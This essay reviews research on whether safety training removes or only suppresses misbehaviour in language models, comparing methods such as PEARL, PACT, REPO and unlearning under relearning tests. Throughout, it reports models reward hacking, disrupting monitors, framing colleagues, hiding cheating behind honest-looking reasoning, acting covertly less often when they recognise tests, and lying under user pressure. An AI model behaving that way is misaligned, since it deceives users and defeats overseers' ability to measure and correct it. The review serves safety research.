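*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three proposed remedies for the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on bad examples such as insecure code. The remedies reduced or eliminated the misbehaviour on standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. But the training context had become an unintended trigger. When prompts resembled the bad training data, the misbehaviour returned, and it was worse than anything in that data.

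Inoculation prompting, one of the remedies, adds to the training prompts an instruction asking for the bad behaviour. The aim is for the model to associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. But statements worded like the instruction could later trigger misbehaviour, even when they meant the opposite. This still happened, but less often, when the model had trained on its own outputs.

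These remedies are meant to limit the harm from bad training data, not to unlearn an existing behaviour with a reward, but the same testing advice applies to both. A developer who knows where a behaviour came from should test the treated model on prompts that resemble that source, because a general set of questions may miss the behaviour.

### Good behaviour in chats, bad behaviour at work

Reinforcement learning can also cause the misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from the company's real training environments. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. After safety training on chat prompts, the models behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model acts over several steps and often uses software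 tools.

This case is closer to ordinary development than a backdoor is, because no one designed the difference in behaviour between chats and agentic tasks. It is a strong reason not to judge a treatment only on the kind of prompt used for training. The experiment was still partly artificial, since the researchers had told the models about the available cheats, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents.

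*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the first part of the study with four open models. Two were Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two were OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. When the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. When the information came only from documents, only the Olmo models learned to cheat. The table shows how often these models gave misaligned responses in four of the tests.

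| Model and run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

A developer who asked only open-ended questions would have found little wrong with any of these models. The results show how much a test on one kind of prompt can miss. They can't confirm that training on chats leaves other misbehaviour in place, because the models received no safety training after they learned to cheat.

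The wider misbehaviour was also inconsistent. Two runs of the same 7B model differed by 26 percentage points on the last test. Cheating may not be the only cause of the misbehaviour, since a comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also drifted towards misalignment. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, training on the documents raised the overall misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen.

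Golechha and colleagues also noticed that in Olmo 32B, a KL penalty with a β of 0.02 produced more unfaithful reasoning than no penalty. The model would work on an honest solution in its written reasoning and then cheat anyway. Someone reading the reasoning to check whether cheating had stopped could easily be misled.

Training can still carry over to new situations. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained models on tasks they could finish while obeying a rule, but breaking the rule earned more reward. Violations became common even when such tasks were a minority of the training data, and they spread to new tasks. When the researchers trained for safe behaviour, it also spread, including to new scenarios, new wording and changes in what the user had authorised.

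*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result. It compared models that learned to imitate a safe teacher with models that imitated one who ignored safety. Both kinds did about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to extend to new ones. The paper attributes this to the complicated ways in which what counts as safe depends on the task. For example, deleting files may be right in one task and forbidden in the next. The two results do not contradict each other, because these models learned by imitation and those in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* by reinforcement learning, but developers still have to test each new kind of task.

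### When the model recognises the test

Even a wide range of tests can mislead if the model behaves better when it detects a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. The study measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against such actions before acting.

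Other researchers independently built more than 180 test environments that differed from those used in training. In these tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained. This is strong evidence against the simplest kind of failure, in which a model learns to behave only on its training tasks. The evidence also comes from large models whose unwanted behaviour nobody had planted.

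The improvement was much smaller on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two measurements use different methods, so the percentages are not directly comparable. OpenAI does not fully understand why the improvements differ, but says one possible reason is that the model recognised the tests.

After the training, the models recognised more often that they were being evaluated. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning and found that this recognition affects how often they act covertly. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested and less common when they added such remarks.

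Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests before training and 90% afterwards, the measured rate drops from 8% to 1%, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Recognition alone could explain o3's improvement only if the share of unrecognised tests fell to about a thirtieth of what it was. That would be an extreme change, so some of the improvement is probably real.

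The study could examine this problem only because the models' reasoning was readable. The unfaithful reasoning in Olmo 32B suggests that developers can't always rely on a model's reasoning to reveal the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning for other skills also made OpenAI's models better at recognising tests. Tests that resemble real use would help, as would comparing test results with the model's behaviour in real conversations.

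### Reinventing a forgotten algorithm

A model that has forgotten a piece of knowledge might also work it out again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this with 20 well-known algorithms. They used GRPO to make three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters forget one algorithm at a time. After a warm start on refusals, the models received a reward of 1 for an answer if a judge model found it readable and free of the forbidden knowledge, and 0 otherwise. On average, the trained models revealed nothing about the algorithm in their answers or their written reasoning on 90% to 96% of test questions.

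The researchers next gave the models programming problems that need the forgotten algorithm, or a variant of it, to finish within a time limit. The models could run code and try again after feedback from a copy of themselves. Without hints, none of the three ever solved the problems for 9 of the 20 algorithms. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

| Algorithm | Purpose | Questions where it revealed nothing | Solved without hints | Solved with step-by-step hints |
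|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | Shortest routes through a network | 72.1% | 55.5% | 85.9% |
| Moore vote | Majority item in a list | 97.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler | Undoing a rearrangement used in text compression | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Strassen | Fast multiplication of matrices | 100% | 0% | 25% |

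A model that solves a problem may have reinvented the algorithm rather than remembered it. People invented all of these algorithms without having been taught them, and some are simple. Kadane's algorithm keeps a running total and starts again when the total drops below zero, so a capable model might well reinvent it. Dijkstra's algorithm looks more like recall. It had the lowest forgetting rate of the 20 in all three models, so unlearning had probably left more of it accessible. Separating reasoning from memory would require knowing how often a model succeeds if it has never seen the algorithm, and pretraining such a model would be prohibitively expensive.

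A model's failure is just as hard to interpret. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues prevented models from writing the tokens of an algorithm's name, without changing the weights. The success rate of four reasoning models fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points, although the models still had all their knowledge of the algorithms. Unlearning may work partly in the same way, by steering the model's reasoning away from the forbidden subject.

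The researchers guarded against this by training only on questions about the algorithms, not on programming problems, and they point out that hints restored much of the lost performance. But when a hint raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on the inverse Burrows–Wheeler problem from 0% to 100%, the model may have either followed the explanation or used it to retrieve knowledge that the training had not removed.

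Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate without hints as an approximate upper limit on what the models could have invented for themselves, since any leftover knowledge would raise it. This holds only if unlearning did not damage the models in other ways. Gemma 4 12B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to an average of 68.0% after unlearning, and to 45.6% after unlearning the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost far less and also failed that problem without hints, so damage cannot fully explain the failures. The success rate also depends on how much help the model gets. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 20.5% of problems without feedback, 30.1% with its own feedback and 36.6% with feedback from a stronger model, but it recovered the same number of different algorithms each time.

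Whether the treated model can reinvent the algorithm therefore does not establish whether the algorithm was removed or only suppressed. It would be more informative to teach the algorithm to both the treated model and a model that had never learned it, because the treated model should learn faster if it still stores the knowledge.

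## Whether further training brings the behaviour back

In a relearning test, researchers train a treated model a little further to see how much of an unwanted behaviour is left in its weights. The test can show this only if they compare the model with one that never had the behaviour.

### The missing comparison

Some behaviours are easy to teach to any model. Suppose a model trained to stop flattering users is then trained on ten flattering examples, and it flatters users in 60% of its answers. If a second model that never flattered anyone reaches only 20% with the same examples, the first model had kept something that made relearning faster. If the second model also reaches 60%, the examples alone explain the result.

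Researchers can test whether unlearning removed knowledge without a comparison model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) had models unlearn facts that could not be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the models on four-fifths of the facts and tested them on the rest. Retraining could not teach the test facts, so any that came back must still have been in the weights. With every unlearning method tested, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 examples, some from Wikipedia articles with almost no connection to the forgotten subject. Tang and Khanna cite both studies as evidence that knowledge returns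 after training on a few related or even unrelated examples.

This design doesn't work for behaviour. A model that learns to flatter people about geography will probably flatter them about history too, so no set of test questions is independent of the training examples. Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning lasts better for facts added by fine-tuning than for facts from pretraining. If the same is true of behaviour, tests on model organisms will overstate how well unlearning lasts, because researchers add the misbehaviour by fine-tuning.

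Newer methods make knowledge harder to relearn. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the directions in which a model's internal states vary most from one text to another. Unlearning mainly moved the states along these few directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ is

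$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a constant. If relearning reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues therefore concentrate unlearning on the low-variance directions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6% on questions about cyberattacks before unlearning. An older method lowered this to 28.7%, but relearning raised it back to 54.6%. The best combination that included the new technique lowered the score to 25.9%, and relearning raised it to only 31.6%. So the 88% recovery found in 2024 no longer describes the best methods, at least for knowledge. These methods change internal states directly and use no reward.

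### How PEARL trains recovery

The most direct comparison of reward-based training with imitation is by He and colleagues. They used two model organisms, the cheating one and the one trained on insecure code.

For the cheating organism, they fine-tuned models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with written reasoning. Four-fifths of the questions included a cue, such as an expert's opinion or a piece of grading code, that pointed to a wrong option. In the example answers, the reasoning mentions the cue partway through, continues as if it hadn't, and ends by choosing the wrong option. They trained the other organism on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model used as the judge, rated 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned.

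The treatments also needed different data. The researchers treated the cheating with 1,000 new questions that contained cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. The broad misalignment has no particular cue to target, so for that they used 500 general questions with safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model.

Ordinary GRPO hardly affects what a model does after a bad start, because its rollouts soon contain so few of them. PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) supplies the bad starts:

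1. Before treatment, the organism writes 50 answers to each training prompt, and the researchers store those that misbehave.
2. During training, the model answers each prompt from scratch several times, as in GRPO.
3. The model also receives the beginning of a stored bad answer, cut off at a random point, and writes several continuations. The main experiments use two such beginnings per prompt.
4. The reward scores only the text that the model adds, and each continuation competes only with others from the same beginning.
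5. The update changes the probabilities of the added tokens and leaves the borrowed beginning out of the calculation.

For example, the borrowed beginning may end with "Wait, I just noticed the hint says the answer should be (E)". If one of four continuations returns to the problem and gives the right answer, it earns +1 and the other three, which pick E, earn −1 each. The advantages are then +1.73 for the recovery and −0.58 for each of the others.

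He et al. compared PEARL with GRPO, SFT and gradient ascent. They also tested Prefix-SFT, which starts from the same bad beginnings but trains the model to imitate a fixed recovery, in which a sentence renouncing the bad start is followed by a good answer. They matched the methods on prompts and weight updates, but PEARL generated up to three times as many answers as GRPO.

### Cheating returns within a few updates

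The cheating rate is how often a model picks the planted option when a cue is present, counting only questions it gets right without the cue. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, the rate was 26.1% originally and 70.3% after the model was trained to cheat. The table shows the rate after each treatment, then after further training on cheating examples or on ordinary reasoning problems.

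| Treatment | Right after treatment | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Gradient ascent only reduced cheating to 44.7%. The other treatments worked well at first, but further training on 2,000 examples, which is only about 16 updates at 128 examples each, undid much of the improvement.

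The effects of GRPO, SFT and Prefix-SFT were about equally durable here, so neither sampling (GRPO) nor practice at recovering (Prefix-SFT) was enough alone. PEARL combines the two and did better. After further training on 2,000 examples of cheating, the PEARL model still cheated less than the original model had before any training to cheat. But the researchers don't report how the original model responds to the same training, so we can't tell whether any of the treatments removed the behaviour.

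Part of PEARL's advantage may come from its larger number of samples. When He and colleagues increased GRPO's groups from four answers to eight, its cheating rate after 2,000 examples was "over 20%", which may be close to PEARL's 21.8% with groups of four. Training on ordinary reasoning problems roughly doubled the cheating rate for SFT, GRPO and PEARL, so PEARL's rate stayed lower because it had started lower.

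Results were quite different for the smaller Qwen3-4B, where GRPO without a warm start collapsed. The cheating rate ended at 74.8%, slightly above where it began, and accuracy on questions without a cue fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. This probably happened because the model cheated so consistently that its samples contained few honest answers to reinforce.

The reward may have caused some of the lost accuracy, though this would not explain why the cheating persisted. GRPO used a reward of −1 for the planted answer and −0.2 for any other wrong answer. In a group with three planted answers and one other wrong answer, the latter gets an advantage of +1.73, so the update reinforces it. PEARL's version discarded such answers.

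SFT was more durable than PEARL on Qwen3-4B. After further training on 500 cheating examples, the cheating rate was about 7.5% with either treatment, but after 2,000 it was clearly lower with SFT. He and colleagues attribute this to SFT's training data, which target the cue directly. Further training on ordinary reasoning problems is a poor test of durability on this model because it suppressed cheating by itself. It cut the cheating rate from 74.8% to 5.2% in the model that had collapsed under GRPO.

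### What the warm start changes

He and colleagues also ran GRPO and PEARL after one pass of SFT on the treatment data. These are the rates of misbehaviour right after treatment:

| Behaviour and model | Method | No warm start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| Cheating, Qwen3-4B | PEARL | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Cheating, GPT-OSS-20B | GRPO | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| Cheating, GPT-OSS-20B | PEARL | 2.0% | 3.6% |
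| Broad misalignment, GPT-OSS-20B | GRPO | 0.25% | 3.15% |
| Broad misalignment, GPT-OSS-20B | PEARL | 0.13% | 1.02% |

Only GRPO on the small model needed the warm start. PEARL worked without it, perhaps because continuations of a half-finished bad answer vary more than answers written from scratch. On Qwen3-4B, the warm start lowered PEARL's accuracy on questions without a cue from 49.7% to 42.5%.

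The warm start appears to do harm in the last two rows, but the evidence is weak. Elsewhere in the paper, the warm-started models have misalignment rates of 0.75% for GRPO and 0% for PEARL before any further training, so differences of a few percentage points may reflect variation between runs.

### Broad misalignment and the model that never had it

For the broad misalignment, He and colleagues did make the comparison that a relearning test needs, by training the treated models and the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never been misaligned, on the same insecure code. The GRPO and PEARL models in this table had a warm start.

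| Model | Before further training | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

All four treated models were harder to make misaligned than the original, and PEARL's model hardly changed. On this test, even SFT meets the part of the definition of removal that concerns relearning.

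The comparison is not clear-cut because the treated models had already trained on this insecure code. If they could still write it fluently, they would have had little left to learn from it, and the updates would have been weaker than in the original model. The safe answers used as treatment may also protect any model, including one that has never misbehaved. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the original model the same safety training and then training it on the insecure code.

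The test is also indirect, because the relearning data contained code while the measurements came from open-ended questions. A low rate therefore means that training on insecure code no longer made the model misbehave on those questions. Training on harmful answers to open-ended questions would be a harder test, and PEARL's model might fail it.

GPT-4o-mini provided both the reward and the main measurements, so a model might have learned to write answers that only GPT-4o-mini scored well. Three other judge models also ranked PEARL first, GRPO second and SFT third after 18,000 examples, which suggests that PEARL's lead doesn't depend on the judge. On 48 questions not used in training, misalignment was 10.4% for SFT, 5.9% for GRPO and 2.0% for PEARL. Extra sampling doesn't explain the lead either. When GRPO had as many rollouts per prompt as PEARL and neither had a warm start, misalignment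 after 18,000 examples was 1.5% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL.

### Does reward change a model more deeply than imitation?

The evidence that ordinary GRPO produces a deeper change than SFT comes from only one behaviour in one model, broad misalignment in GPT-OSS-20B. GRPO was clearly more durable there, but it was no better against cheating in the same model. On Qwen3-4B, it failed to suppress cheating without a warm start. When He and colleagues repeated the broad misalignment experiment on Qwen3-8B, GRPO and a variant of SFT both kept the rate at or below about 2% throughout. The original Qwen3-8B reached only 13 to 14% under the same training, so there was less room for the methods to differ.

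The case for PEARL is stronger. PEARL and Prefix-SFT use the same bad beginnings but differ in how the model learns from them, and PEARL was much more durable on both behaviours in GPT-OSS-20B. One plausible reason is that Prefix-SFT teaches a single scripted recovery, while PEARL reinforces whatever recoveries the model finds. These are already fairly natural for the model, so learning to produce them may require less change elsewhere. But SFT was more durable than PEARL on Qwen3-4B, and the researchers had planted both behaviours by fine-tuning. It is still unclear whether PEARL works as well on flattery or toxicity that a model picked up in ordinary training.

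### Deception that ten examples restore

Tang and Khanna studied a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. Two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek's R1, gave false answers under pressure despite having the correct information. Tang and Khanna tried to remove this behaviour by training the models through imitation, without a reward.

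PACT starts by asking the model the same question with and without pressure. It keeps the cases where the model answers truthfully without pressure but contradicts that answer under pressure. It then trains the model to respond to the pressured prompt with its own reasoning and answer from the neutral one. PACT adds a short passage at the start of the reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides not to let it affect the answer. It alternates this training with ordinary tasks in which the model should follow its instructions, such as keeping a secret or playing a character.

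Both additions are meant to prevent what Tang and Khanna call context blindness. A model that learns only to give its neutral answer under pressure also starts to ignore harmless instructions, and its reasoning rarely mentions the user. The table compares this simpler method with PACT on QwQ-32B. The "hardened" version of the simpler method includes training against a simulated relearning attack. The deception rates come from an automated check for false claims.

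| Treatment | Deception | Deception after ten examples | Secrets kept (of 30) | Instructions followed | Reasoning mentions the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | not reported | 27 | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| Neutral answers only | 1.0% | 65.2% | 2 | 74.8% | 34% |
| Neutral answers, hardened | 3.5% | 4.0% | 2 | 70.6% | 7% |
| PACT | 2.8% | 59.3% | 28 | 93.6% | 99.4% |

After a judge had checked the flagged answers, the deception rate with PACT was 1.0% on QwQ-32B, down from 66.6%, and 2.5% on the R1 model, down from 50.4%. PACT kept nearly all the useful behaviour that the simpler treatment destroyed. The main change was that the model deferred less to users on questions it could not answer itself. On those questions, QwQ-32B agreed with a correct suggestion 82% of the time before PACT and 30% afterwards.

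Ten training steps on deceptive answers restored most of the deception, with little difference between questions from the treatment data and questions the model had not seen in treatment. On the R1 model, deception after relearning was 78 to 79%, higher than before treatment. In the versions the researchers tested, 100 steps of harmless training on the model's own honest answers left the rate almost unchanged. Probes of the models' internal states suggest that relearning is quick because the model still detects the pressure and the treatment only adds a correction in the later layers, which a few updates can cancel.

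Tang and Khanna also gave the same ten examples to the untreated models and tested them on the questions where they had originally resisted the pressure. One model now gave in on 44% of these questions and the other on 31%. The treated models gave in more often, which suggests that they had kept some of the behaviour. But their rates cover all the test questions, including those where the original model had already given in. The questions it had resisted are probably the hardest to make it lie about, so the comparison exaggerates how much easier relearning was. It would be fairer to score the treated models only on the questions that the original models had resisted.

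Hardening simulates the attack during training. At each training step, the software trains a temporary copy of the model on deceptive answers for 16 steps, works out which change would make the copy honest again, and applies that change to the real model. This takes about ten times as much computation per step. The hardened model withstood an attack with ten examples but not one with 25 on QwQ-32B, and an attacker who tripled the learning rate brought deception back to 72.9%. The hardened model also used its context even less than the model without hardening. Tang and Khanna tested hardening only with the simpler treatment and suggest combining it with PACT's targets next.

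We can't tell from these results whether a reward would have made the treatment last longer, because the study didn't include a reward-based method such as GRPO. They do show that training a model on its own text is not enough to make the change last. The attack was also much more direct than the one on broad misalignment, since it trained the model on exactly the behaviour that the researchers then measured. We therefore can't rank the two methods by comparing PEARL's low rates after 18,000 examples of insecure code with PACT's high rates after ten deceptive answers.

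### Erasing the internal signs of toxicity

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, try to change what happens inside the model as well as its answers. Their method, REPO, uses pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, like DPO. A small classifier examines the model's internal state at each token and tries to tell which kind of continuation it belongs to, while the language model learns to make the classifier fail. Leaving out the classifier's own training, the language model minimises

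$$L=\alpha L_{\text{keep}}-(1-\alpha)L_{\text{classifier}}$$

where $L_{\text{classifier}}$ is the classifier's error, $L_{\text{keep}}$ is a KL penalty with the reference model first, and α sets the balance. If the two kinds of text produce the same final state, the model must also predict the same next words after both, so it cannot carry on in a toxic direction. The penalty covers only harmless continuations. It therefore doesn't protect toxic text, unlike a penalty over everything the model writes.

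For the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned the treated models on ten toxic examples. The table gives average toxicity scores on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

| Treatment | GPT-2 Medium, treated | GPT-2 Medium, after relearning | Gemma 2B, treated | Gemma 2B, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513 | not reported | 0.486 | not reported |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
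| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |

On GPT-2 Medium, training on the ten toxic examples undid 29% of REPO's improvement, compared with 46% for DPO and 52% for NPO. On Gemma 2B, it undid about 15% of REPO's improvement and 25% of DPO's. Training on 1,000 harmless examples usually changed toxicity only slightly, but it raised DPO's score on Gemma 2B to 0.304, the same score as after training on the ten toxic examples. REPO therefore slows relearning, but the claim that it stops such attacks is too strong. The table also lacks the baseline needed to interpret these results, since ten toxic examples might raise the toxicity of any model.

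Another test shows that some of the behaviour remained in GPT-2 Medium. The researchers measured the average difference between the internal states of the treated and original models on toxic text, then removed that difference while the treated model was writing. Without any further training, REPO's toxicity score rose from 0.206 to 0.308, slightly more than it did after training on the ten toxic examples. On Gemma 2B it rose only from 0.215 to 0.217. REPO may therefore have removed the behaviour more thoroughly from the larger model, but a stronger classifier might still find toxicity that this one missed. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did not compare REPO with reward-based methods such as Quark or PPO.

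### Training a fresh model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another. If the treated model no longer shows a behaviour in its outputs, a fresh student has no examples of it to learn from, even if the treated model's weights still encode it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a method called UNDO, in which the student starts as a copy of the treated model instead of a fresh model. UNDO adds random noise to the copy's weights to damage what is left of the forgotten material, then trains the copy to match the treated model's outputs.

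The experiments with UNDO covered knowledge and abilities such as arithmetic, not behaviour. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, UNDO made two unlearning methods more resistant to relearning in every configuration tested. It adds little work for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because the only extra step is to unlearn the material first. For behaviour, much would depend on the distillation prompts. The student would copy any flattery that the treated model still produces on them, and they might not include the situations in which people later use the student.

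The other option is to avoid teaching the model the behaviour during pretraining. Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using a reward in pretraining and found that labelling text as good or bad generally worked best. The labelled models kept most of their abilities and wrote better-behaved text even when the researchers searched for prompts that would provoke them. Unlikelihood training, which penalises the tokens of bad text directly, held up better than labelling against such prompts in the toxicity experiments. Scoring all the training text adds little to the total cost of pretraining, but a company with a finished model would have to repeat the pretraining.

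Resisting hostile prompts is also different from resisting further training. A model that learned from labelled text can still write the bad kind, so a few examples might be enough to make it do so without the label. A model pretrained without the bad text would be a better comparison for relearning tests. The models in this study are small enough that researchers could pretrain one with toxic text and another without it. They could then apply the unlearning method to the first, train both on the same ten toxic examples and see which becomes toxic sooner.
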